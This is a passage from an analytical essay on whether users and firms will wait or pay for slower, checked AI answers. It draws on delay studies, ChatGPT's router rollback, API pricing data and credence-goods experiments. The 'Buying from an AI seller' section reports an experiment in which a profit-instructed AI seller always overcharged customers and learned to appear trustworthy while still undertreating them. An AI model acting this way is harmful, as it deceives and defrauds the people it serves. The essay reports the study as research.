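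People whose own search had gone badly would wait 10 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for those who had found the best possible results. In a second survey of 1,335 people, respondents would wait longest for a perfect answer and least for a slightly better one. Users will often see no improvement from a check that leaves most answers unchanged, like the one in the worked example.

Three years later, Burton and Collins-Thompson, in *User Behavior in Asynchronous Slow Search*, tested a working system on 44 people, most of them students. They first asked participants how long they would wait for perfect results to a search that had previously defeated them. The average was 9.5 minutes. The answers fitted a curve in which the share of people still willing to wait after t minutes is

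**w = exp(−0.11 × t)**

so about a tenth of those remaining give up with each further minute. On this curve, 85% of people would wait for a 90-second check and 58% would wait five minutes. Only 11% would wait 20 minutes, the average time for Anthropic's Code Review. These are hypothetical waits for a perfect result, with the freedom to do something else in the meantime.

The participants then had to answer questions such as which five video games featured the music of Pharrell Williams. Some had an ordinary search engine, and others also had a "Work Harder" button, which gave their query five minutes of extra processing while they kept searching. The processing was simulated. The researchers had chosen good documents in advance, and for one group the server moved them steadily to the top of the results list.

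Most people who pressed the button waited. In the group whose results kept improving, slow queries ran for an average of 227 seconds out of a possible 300. The survey's curve, with a five-minute limit, would have given an average of 231 seconds. The match is probably partly luck, because so few people pressed the button, but it is some evidence, though weak, that what people say about waiting reflects what they do. Four of the 28 people who had the button complained, without prompting, that the wait was too long.

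Practice also helped. About twice as many participants used the button in their second task as in their first. They also searched less on their own while it ran, so they seem to have begun to rely on it.

For another group, the good documents stayed in the middle of the list throughout. These people had no reason to wait, but nothing on the screen showed this. Their slow queries ran for an average of 136 seconds in the first task and even longer, 267 seconds, in the second. (A later table in the paper gives slightly different averages.)

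The button did not produce better answers either. The share of correct items was 83% with the ordinary search engine, 85% when the good documents stayed in place and 72% when they moved up. None of the differences were significant, but with about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been. Participants whose results improved noticed the improvement and rated the button higher for making the task easier. As in Tan's experiment, the wait had a clearer effect on people's opinions of the system than on what they got out of it.

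### ChatGPT's automatic choice

The largest real-world trial of slower answers began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose the model for users. Before then, users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess".

The share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan using them rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Altman in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Most of the people who started using these models had not asked for a slower one.

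The launch went badly for other reasons. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes users who resented losing control and some who suspected OpenAI of passing off weaker models as better ones. Within days, OpenAI raised usage limits, brought back the older GPT-4o for some paying users, and said it had fixed faults in the routing. The higher limits may account for part of the rise in the use of reasoning.

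Four months later, OpenAI switched the router off for free users and for Go, its cheapest subscription. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the announcement to 11 December 2025. The fast model became the default, and anyone who wanted reasoning had to select it from a menu. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI's release note, which gave the reason as "to maximise choice".

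An unnamed source, whom The Decoder describes as familiar with the situation, gave WIRED a different reason. The source said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that, based on feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Neither the source nor OpenAI gave a figure for the drop in daily users.

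If the source is right, this is the best evidence available that people won't wait for better AI answers, since it comes from hundreds of millions of users who could leave at any time. But an obvious rival explanation is that reasoning costs OpenAI money, and free users paid nothing towards it. Suppose everyone sends the same number of questions, and those who use a reasoning model use it for all of them. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the low end of Zellinger and Thomson's range, then raising the share of free users who use reasoning from 1% to 7% raises the average cost of an answer by about half. At a hundred times, the high end, the average cost quadruples. The true increase was smaller, because most of these people surely got slow answers to only some of their questions.

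The details of the rollback fit the cost explanation well. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, although a far larger share of Plus users were getting slow answers. If waiting had been the only problem, OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to remove the router for them. But subscribers may ask harder questions and mind the wait less, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Loss of control is another possible explanation. With the router, a reply might take two seconds or several minutes, and users didn't know which to expect. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which both unexpectedly slow and unexpectedly fast responses reduced people's confidence in a system. The fast model had also improved by December, which made automatic reasoning less valuable. OpenAI made this argument about one of the router's safety functions, which had been to send people showing signs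 of distress to a model better suited to them. It said GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests.

Cost was probably the main reason for the rollback, with users' impatience a plausible second. OpenAI might have paid more for slow answers if they had brought people back the next day, but according to the source, they drove people away. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what happened to daily use among comparable people with and without the router. The rollback shows that OpenAI didn't think automatic reasoning was worth its price for free users, but without those numbers we can't tell how many of them would have accepted the wait.

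### What ChatGPT does by default in late 2026

OpenAI has since gone further in the same direction. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus and Pro users lost automatic switching from Instant to reasoning on 14 September 2026. Those who leave the setting on Instant now get the fast mode however hard the question is, unless ChatGPT switches models for safety reasons.

In August, OpenAI gave Free and Go users a Think button and unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) reports that the same update gave Plus and Pro users an option for more reliable answers. Offering unlimited chat while keeping extra reasoning behind a button makes sense if fast answers have become cheap to serve but slow ones are still expensive.

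Since April, ChatGPT has had a feature called Fast answers, which can answer common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls, faster than Instant. It replies at once if it has a high-confidence answer ready, and doesn't consult the user's past chats. Users can turn the feature off.

OpenAI has also tried to make the remaining waits less noticeable. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings as they come in. That gives people something to read, but OpenAI describes the later text as adding to what they have already read, not correcting it. Some people who ask for a picture can play Snake while they wait. Much longer jobs have moved to separate products, such as ChatGPT Work, where the user hands over a task and leaves.

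In June, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT, but Instant was also the default, so its popularity may not reflect a preference for speed. Fewer than one in a hundred free users used reasoning when they had to select it themselves, but at least seven times as many did when the router chose for them. The Decoder points out that most users don't know that different models exist, so people who leave the setting alone may not be choosing between speed and accuracy.

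### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the delay with what people expected. Google used to print the search time above its results. Teevan and colleagues quote an example of 0.29 seconds, which an extra 0.4 seconds would more than double. People don't expect a friend to reply that quickly. In a study that Teevan and colleagues review, only 43% of people who asked their social network a question got a reply within an hour, but 93.5% felt that they got a prompt answer. Some of Intercom's customers complained that Fin answered emails too fast, because an instant reply looked suspicious.

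The kind of task probably matters for the same reason. A one-second delay doubles the time for someone who wants to find the Facebook login page in a second, but another five minutes matters little to someone who has already searched for half an hour. Tan and colleagues found that delay had much the same effect on creation and advice tasks, but both were open-ended writing tasks. They didn't test quick factual questions, where users are most likely to mistake a pause for a fault.

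Whether users were free to leave explains why some studies found that delays reduced use and others found that delays raised ratings. Google's searchers could go elsewhere or not search at all, and some did. Tan's participants were being paid, so their dissatisfaction could show up only in their ratings, which the delay raised. Only Intercom's test let people both leave and give an opinion, and both effects seem to have occurred. Some customers gave up during the wait, while others thought slightly better of the answer. A developer who looks only at ratings from the people who stayed would miss those who left and conclude that users prefer slower answers.

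It also matters whether users chose to wait. People who pressed "Work Harder" had a problem they wanted solved, knew that the software was working on it, and could cancel or do something else in the meantime, and most let it run. The router's users learned that the wait would be long only after it had begun. The gym member who asks ChatGPT to double-check her contract has chosen to wait, and 90 seconds is well within what people accept when they have made that choice. If ChatGPT started the same check without asking when she only wanted to know the gym's opening hours, she would have good reason to close the app.

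That comparison relies on studies that differ in many other ways, and none of them tested choice directly. A developer could test it by offering the same 90-second check to three random groups of users. One group would get the check automatically, one would get a button to request it, and one would get the button and a notification when the check was done. Brutlag's results suggest running the test for at least six weeks and watching what people do after it ends. The test should also record how many people leave before the answer arrives, and not count them as satisfied.

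## How strongly do buyers respond to price, and what do they pay for speed?

People in the delay experiments paid the same however long their answers took. But firms that build AI into their own products pay by the token, and they can often choose to pay more for a faster supplier. Their purchases are evidence of *revealed preference* (what people's choices show they want), which can differ from *stated preference* (what they say they want).

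Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Its website lists the companies that run each model, with their prices, speeds and traffic. Economists use such data to estimate an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity bought when price, or latency, rises by 1%. If the price elasticity is −1, a seller that raises its price by 1% loses about 1% of its sales and takes in about as much money as before. Demand is elastic if buyers respond more strongly than that, and inelastic if they respond less.

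### The same model from different sellers

Expensive models tend to be better, so heavy use of an expensive model doesn't prove that buyers ignore price. Open models offer a way around this problem. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so several companies can sell the same model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used 32,539 OpenRouter records, each covering one company selling one open model on one day. They estimated this equation:

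**log(tokens) = β1 × log(price) + β2 × log(throughput) + β3 × log(latency) + β4 × log(context) + M + S + error**

Throughput is how many tokens per second the seller delivers, latency is the time to first token, and context is the longest text the seller accepts. All the variables are in logarithms, so β1 is the price elasticity and β3 is the latency elasticity.

M is a separate constant for each model on each day. It accounts for anything that affects every seller of a model at once, such as the release of a better rival model. S is a constant for each seller of each model, and accounts for lasting differences between sellers, such as a good reputation. The estimates therefore depend on how a seller's traffic changes when its price or speed changes relative to other sellers of the same model.

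Demirer and colleagues also ran simpler versions, which show why the constants matter.

| What the regression holds constant | Price elasticity | Latency elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| The day | −0.55 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| The day and the model | −1.08 | −0.31 |
| The model on that day, and the seller | −1.11 | −0.13 |

The last row gives the preferred estimates. A 10% higher price goes with about 10% fewer tokens, and doubled latency goes with about 9% fewer. The 95% range for the price elasticity is wide, from about −0.7 to −1.5, so we can't tell whether a seller that raised its price would earn more or less. The range for doubled latency is also wide, from roughly 4% to 13% fewer tokens.

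Together, the two effects imply that a seller whose latency doubled would have to cut its price by about 8% to keep the same traffic. Suppose a request uses 5,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, so that it costs a quarter of a cent, and the wait for the first token grows from one second to two. An 8% discount on that request works out to about 70 cents per hour of added waiting. Hardly anyone values their time that low, so much of this traffic probably comes from software that runs with nobody watching.

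The estimates suggest that a seller whose check doubled the price and delayed the first token from 1 second to 90 would lose 54% of its tokens because of the price and 44% of the rest because of the wait, or about three quarters in all. Few sellers in the data can have been nearly that slow, so the figure for the wait is little more than a guess. Both figures assume that customers get nothing in return, since every seller in the comparison offered the same model, so the check would have to be valuable enough to win those customers back.

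### Why these elasticities are uncertain

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's routing algorithm. Customers can pick a seller themselves or leave the choice to the algorithm, which takes price into account. When a seller raises its price, the algorithm may send requests elsewhere without any customer noticing.

Popularity also affects speed, because a rush of requests slows a seller down. In the preferred estimate, sellers with higher throughput had slightly less traffic, although the effect was not statistically significant. One would expect customers to prefer faster sellers, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the result to limited capacity. If busy sellers are also slower to start answering, the latency estimate of −0.13 understates how much customers dislike waiting. The price estimate is less affected by this problem, since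 it hardly changed when they left out the speed measures.

Customers who leave one seller can get the same model from another, so total use of the model falls by less than that seller's traffic. A developer that slowed down a model nobody else sold might lose fewer customers. But these are day-to-day responses, and a firm may take months to redesign a product around a cheaper or faster supplier.

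The sample is also narrow. It leaves out closed models (those whose files the developer doesn't release) because every authorised seller charges nearly the same price for them. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), and its customers are mostly app developers, many at start-ups.

The working paper called these elasticities preliminary. The version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026), by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, leaves them out of its abstract. It also drops the working paper's second data source, Microsoft's cloud service, which was not used to estimate the elasticities. For now, the most precise estimate the evidence supports is close to −1, for open models in the short run.

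### Why OpenRouter calls demand inelastic

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and concluded that demand is inelastic. Most of them work at OpenRouter, and two work at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They plotted each model's total use against the average price its users paid and found an almost flat trend. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06.

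This compares different models with each other. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and customers used it about 50% more. Many buyers therefore thought Claude was worth the money, but we can't infer how much they would have used it if Anthropic had charged 10% more for the same model.

The table above shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.55 when they compared different models on the same day, and twice that when they compared sellers of a single model. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't attempt to analyse causes, so their flat line is best read as a description of the market.

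If a developer charges more for a slower, checked service and customers notice no improvement, it should expect losses closer to Demirer's estimate. The flat line shows that a developer can charge more and keep its customers if they believe the product is better.

### A sale on closed models

Price cuts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026 tested how buyers respond to the price of closed models. The family had three versions, Sol (the most capable), Terra (in the middle) and Luna (the cheapest). On 27 July, OpenRouter began offering Terra and Luna at half price. Three days later, OpenAI also cut its own prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI's cuts came only three weeks after the models' release, and that cheap Chinese open models had been putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

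With both reductions, Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna cost 90% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by 11%. Taken at face value, these figures give price elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna.

These estimates probably overstate the effect of price, because the models had been on sale for less than three weeks and were still gaining users. The price of both models doubled when the half-price offer ended on 14 August. Over the next six days, their use averaged 38% more than during the offer, whereas an elasticity of −1.11 implies a fall of about half. Something other than price was driving growth, and it presumably also increased use during the offer.

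Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens grew by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain came from rival developers. This doesn't show that people want more AI in total when it gets cheaper, but many buyers of closed models will evidently switch for a lower price, which is hard to reconcile with calling demand inelastic.

Sol's traffic grew slightly during the sale, even though Luna cost a fiftieth as much per token. Forkast, a trade news site, puts Luna's quality at about 85% of Sol's. Sol's users either needed the extra quality or had not yet tested whether they did.

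### Paying more for the same score

Buyers also pay much more for closed models than for open ones that score equally well on tests. Demirer and colleagues compared prices using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. At the same score, an open model was 87% cheaper, so a closed one cost over seven times as much. Closed models still handled between 55% and 75% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. Nagle and Yue put their average share at 80% and their price at six times that of open models.

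One possible explanation is reliability. Two models with the same score may differ in how consistently they repeat a success, and the index would largely not measure that difference. Aubakirova and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that buyers of the expensive Claude models pay for better reasoning and reliability, and that developers hesitate to build on cheap models that are "not quite reliable".

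Demirer and colleagues can't confirm that perceived reliability explains part of the premium, because their data show which models people used and what they paid, but not the questions or answers needed to measure errors. They suggest the premium could also arise because the index misses useful abilities, or because buyers prefer a familiar brand, worry about privacy or want better customer support. Testing the reliability explanation would require measuring consistency in open and closed models with equal scores, then checking whether the more consistent ones sell for more. Perceived reliability is a plausible part of the premium, but its share is unknown.

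The premium for closed models may also be weakening. Forkast cites a July 2026 CNBC investigation that found Chinese models had reached 46% of American firms' token use on OpenRouter. If closed models are more reliable, many firms have decided they can do without the extra reliability or make up for it with their own checks.

Few buyers insist on the best model available. In December 2025, the top model scored over 0.7 on the index, but about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less, and the median was 0.44. Demirer and colleagues conclude that, for many uses, the best models' extra ability doesn't justify their price. Buyers' spending varies widely with the kind of work.

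Still, the median had been only 0.30 in January of that year, while the average price per token stayed roughly constant. Passages from the journal version in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter, interpret this as firms using lower prices to buy better AI. The firms could have kept the old quality and spent less. Buyers might also spend future savings on checking, but a check often makes people wait, while a stronger model usually doesn't require them to change how they work.

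### The price of an hour saved

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so their price lists show what it costs to avoid waiting. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the fast rate as $150 per million tokens written and the standard rate as $25. In late May, Anthropic added Opus 4.8 to the list, with fast mode at $50, twice the standard rate.

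Suppose a job requires 100,000 tokens of output, and the model writes 60 tokens per second at standard speed and 150 in fast mode. Fast mode cuts the time from about 28 minutes to 11, saving nearly 17 minutes. At the February price, it added $12.50 to the cost of the job, or $45 per hour saved. From May it added $2.50, or $9 per hour saved. Someone whose time is worth $40 an hour, like the user in the worked example, should have paid for fast mode in May but not in February.

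The length of the job makes no difference to this result, since both the extra cost and the time saved grow with the number of tokens. In general,

**price per hour saved = 3,600 × (m − 1) × P × r / (1 − 1/s)**

where m is the price multiple, P is the standard price per token, r is the standard speed in tokens per second and s is how many times faster the fast mode runs. A slower model makes fast mode a better bargain, because each token it speeds up saves more time.

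Faster output has cost twice the standard price since May, but the standard prices have changed. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Opus 5.5 now costs $20 per million tokens written, which lowers the price of an hour saved to $7.20 on the same assumptions about speed. An hour saved costs $14.40 with the more expensive Fable 5.2. OpenAI matched Anthropic's terms in July, offering up to 2.5 times the speed on Sol for twice the price, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

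These figures leave out the cost of the text the model reads, which fast mode also doubles. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model mainly writes faster, and the time to first token is not the main gain. If an Opus 5.5 job reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000, the surcharge is as large for reading as for writing, so an hour saved costs $14.40 instead of $7.20.

Switching to fast mode in the middle of a conversation costs even more. Fast mode can't use the copy of the conversation that Anthropic has stored for standard mode, so the customer pays the full fast rate for the model to read everything again. For a 500,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5, that costs $4, compared with about 10 cents to continue at standard speed.

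### Six ways to buy the same answer

OpenAI sells a wider range of speeds. The table shows the cost of 100,000 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, again excluding the cost of input.

| Service | Price | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast | $12.00 ($24.00 from March 2027) | 3 times (6 times from March 2027) |
| Fast | $8.00 | 2 times |
| Standard | $4.00 | – |
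| In the background, within 2 hours | $2.80 | 30% off |
| In the background, within 8 hours | $2.40 | 40% off |
| Batch | $2.00 | 50% off |

The most expensive option costs six times as much as the cheapest for the same model, and from March it will cost twelve times as much.

Each step up in speed costs more per hour saved than the one before. Moving from Standard to Fast costs $14.40 per hour saved. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs $31 per additional hour saved, and will cost $126 from March, because the job takes only 11 minutes in Fast mode and there is little waiting left to remove. These figures assume that Standard runs at 60 tokens per second, Fast is 2.5 times as fast as Standard, and Ultrafast is eight times as fast as Standard, the maximum Nvidia gives for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

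Customers who accept a delay save far less per hour than others pay to avoid one. A customer who gives OpenAI two hours to finish the job saves $1.20, or 60 cents an hour if the job takes the full two hours. Allowing six more hours saves another 40 cents, less than 7 cents an hour. Accepting the delay only makes sense for someone who isn't waiting for the answer, such as a firm that sorts the day's customer emails overnight. Such a firm's w in the decision rule is close to zero.

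The batch discount could also pay for checking. At half price, a firm can have a model write an answer and review it in a second call for no more than the standard price of the answer alone, provided the review uses no more tokens than the draft. Anthropic offers the same 50% discount for batch work. Firms that can wait until morning therefore don't need to pay more than the standard price for a checked answer, but they do need to be willing to spend the discount on checking instead of keeping it.

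Fast service costs more to provide, as Erdil's model showed, but its price also reflects the sellers' strategy. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares AI with airlines and telecommunications, where sellers offer several levels of service so that customers sort themselves by how much they mind waiting. Airlines charge business travellers more partly because those travellers are willing to pay it. Fast-mode prices may likewise reflect what the most impatient customers will pay more than what the average customer will. That would help explain why the prices come to $7 or $14 an hour when OpenRouter's traffic implied about 70 cents.

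### Who buys the extra speed?

A listed price doesn't show how many people pay it. If a developer chooses fast mode at $9 per hour saved, an hour of her time is worth at least $9 to her. If she declines, she may value her time at less than that, or she may be working on something else while the model runs. We would need to know what share of customers accept to say which choice is typical, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives that share in its fast mode documentation.

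The rules for using fast mode suggest that both cost and the kind of work limit demand. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where someone is waiting, and standard mode for long tasks the model does alone. Subscribers pay for fast mode separately, even if they have normal allowance left. On plans for teams and large companies, it stays off until an account owner turns it on, and companies can make employees opt in again every session to control costs. Because the employer pays for fast mode and not the employee who is waiting, low uptake in a company might reflect its budget rules more than its staff's patience.

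Anthropic has since extended fast mode to more models and to Google's cloud, so some customers were probably buying it. The price cut from six times the standard price to twice the standard price is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to provide the speed, or too few customers may have paid the original price.

Some buyers may want predictability more than speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises more consistent speed even at peak demand. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, some large customers can get credits when OpenAI misses its latency targets, according to the *Fast mode FAQ*. A company whose own customers are waiting can plan more easily around a response that always takes five seconds than around one that usually takes two but sometimes takes twenty.

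*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies selling the same open model and found a similar pattern, with the more expensive companies usually faster. The typical rank correlation between price and latency was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every step up in price brought a shorter wait. The relationship held for all ten models and was slightly stronger without Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which specialise in fast hardware. Some customers presumably choose the expensive, fast companies, which would otherwise struggle to stay in business. But Demirer's latency elasticity suggests that the average customer will pay only a little more for a quicker start.

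### What people say they would pay

In a Korean survey of 802 adults in October 2026, 59% ranked accuracy and reliability first and 15% ranked speed first, but 36% said they would pay nothing.

Respondents can rank accuracy first without giving anything up, so the ranking doesn't show how much speed or money they would trade for it. The two results don't necessarily conflict. If both percentages cover everyone in the survey, the people who would pay nothing could all be among the 41% who ranked something else first. They could also all be among the 59% who ranked accuracy first, in which case most of that group would refuse to pay.

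We would learn more from a *choice experiment*, in which participants choose repeatedly between made-up products that differ in price, error rate and waiting time. Researchers use the choices to work out how much each feature is worth to participants. If people are equally likely to choose a $20 monthly plan with an 8% error rate and an equally fast $26 plan with a 2% error rate, they value the six-point reduction at $6 a month. Someone who asks 100 questions a month would be paying $1 for each error avoided. The check in the worked example cost about $23 per error avoided, including the user's time, so this person would turn it down for everyday questions, even if they ranked accuracy highly in a survey.

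The same experiment could also vary the wait and test whether people who accept a 90-second check at no charge still want it for an extra $6. Its weakness is that participants don't actually pay. A developer could get firmer evidence by offering real customers a checked service at randomly assigned prices and counting how many buy it and how many renew after a month. Renewals would matter because paying customers usually have to guess the error rate from the answers they get, while participants in a choice experiment are told each product's rate.

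## Can buyers tell which answers are reliable, and do guarantees help?

A seller who spends money on checking has to convince buyers that the checking happened and worked. A competitor can label an unchecked answer "verified", save the cost and charge the same price. Buyers who suspect this won't pay extra for either product, so sales of checked answers can stay low even when most people would gladly pay extra for them if they could tell which answers had been checked.

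### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. An owner learns from driving a car whether it is a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang), but a buyer can't tell by looking. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so the cars left for sale are worse than average.

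The same thing can happen to AI answers. Suppose equal numbers of firms sell three kinds of contract review that buyers can't tell apart.

| Kind of review | Cost to the seller | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | $1 | $2 |
| Checked once | $4 | $5 |
| Checked thoroughly | $7 | $8 |

Each kind of review is worth $1 more than it costs, so buyers and firms could both gain from the sale of all three. But a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is $5. Firms that check thoroughly would lose $2 on every sale at that price, so they stop selling thoroughly checked reviews. The remaining reviews are worth $3.50 on average. Once buyers realise this, firms that check once would lose 50 cents on every sale, so they stop selling those reviews too. Only unchecked reviews remain, at $2 or less. Anyone looking only at the sales figures would wrongly conclude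 that buyers don't care about checking.

In Akerlof's own model, the market disappears altogether. The quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price of p (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality is p/2, and the average car is worth this much to a buyer:

**1.5 × p/2 = 0.75 × p**

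That is always less than the price, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI developers often don't know whether a particular answer is right. Akerlof notes that trade survives if both sides are equally unsure about each item. But a developer knows whether a check ran, how often the system failed in internal tests and which model wrote the answer, and the user usually doesn't. The ChatGPT subscribers who suspected OpenAI of quietly giving them weaker models had the same worry as Akerlof's car buyers.

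According to Akerlof, brands offer some protection because a disappointed customer can stop buying. That only works if the customer finds out about the error.

### Errors that nobody discovers

If the gym member gets the wrong cancellation date, she will find out when the gym bills her for another year. A tenant who is wrongly told that her landlord doesn't owe her a refund may never find out. The tenant's answer is a *credence good*, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973.

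*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a slightly different definition, in which customers can see whether their problem is solved but not whether they needed what they bought. In the paper's example, a mechanic can replace parts that were fine, do too little to fix the car, or charge for a filter he never changed. An AI company could similarly run an expensive model on an easy question, a cheap one on a hard question, or bill for a check it never made.

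Dulleck and colleagues set up a laboratory market with 936 participants to find out what keeps sellers honest. Each customer had either a small or a large problem and didn't know which. The seller could tell, and chose between a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems and an expensive one that fixed either. Customers could stay out of the market and keep a small sum.

In some versions of the game, sellers had to solve the customer's problem, a rule Dulleck and colleagues call *liability*. In others, sellers could charge only for the treatment they had provided, a rule called *verifiability*. This rule proves what the seller did but not whether it was enough, so it is different from verification. The table shows the results when each customer met one anonymous seller at a time.

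| Rule | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | 81% |

Verifiability had almost no effect, although standard theory predicted that either rule would be enough. Without liability, sellers gave the cheap treatment to more than half of the customers who needed the expensive one. Of the customers who had just received too little treatment, 32% bought again in the next round, compared with 57% of those whose treatment had worked.

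When customers could choose among several sellers, prices fell and 73% bought even without any rule, but the gains from trade hardly increased because sellers still gave too little treatment.

With liability, customers paid about 10% more for treatment on average than with no rule, but their average profit doubled. This is good evidence that people will pay more for a guarantee, provided that it always works. It did in the laboratory because the software didn't let sellers leave a problem unsolved.

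### Buying from an AI seller

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a similar market online and replaced the human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. He instructed it to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. With no rules, between 44% and 50% of customers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% who approached a human one. With liability, 77% or 78% approached each kind of seller.

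Customers were right to be wary. With no rules, the AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while only 15% to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge. Liability stopped the AI sellers from leaving problems unsolved but not from overcharging. With two of the three AI versions, customers protected by liability still earned about a quarter less than they did with human sellers.

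One of Erlei's results shows how easily an AI can look trustworthy. Erlei gave one version of the AI data from the human market, and it learned to set prices that earned it the same profit on either treatment. Customers took this as a sign that the seller had no reason to cheat. Under verifiability, they approached it as often as they approached a human seller, but it still gave them the cheap treatment.

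Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When customers could see the chosen goal, sellers who set the AI to maximize total benefit won most of the business, and the market worked well even without liability. When the goals were hidden, the improvement disappeared. Customers could trust the disclosure because the experimenter vouched for it, but a real company would need someone else to vouch for its statement of its model's goal.

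### How people react when an AI expresses doubt

An AI can also tell users how sure it is. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

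People in that group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% of those who saw the same answers without any expression of doubt. But they were less interested in using the system again, rating their intention at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", didn't reduce people's interest in using the system again, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

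These warnings were as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so people couldn't use them to tell the two apart. A more selective warning seems to work better. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to compare cars using an AI search tool. For some, the tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had generated with low confidence. On a question the AI usually got wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting and 53% with it. When the tool also marked high-confidence figures in green, 58% chose correctly. Most of the gain came from people who saw a doubtful figure and searched again.

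Participants rated the highlighted versions slightly lower for reliability and overall experience, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest drop in ratings.

Without warnings, people didn't notice the errors. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, Spatharioti and colleagues compared the AI tool with an ordinary search engine. AI users took half as long and enjoyed the task much more. On the question where the AI tended to fail, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated their tools equally reliable. The experiments used OpenAI models available in spring 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but fewer errors won't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to notice.

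### Explanations and unopened sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the reasons given for an answer can be as convincing when the answer is wrong as when it is right. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

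| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 in both cases. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

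Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When people opened a source under a wrong answer, 37% of them submitted the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

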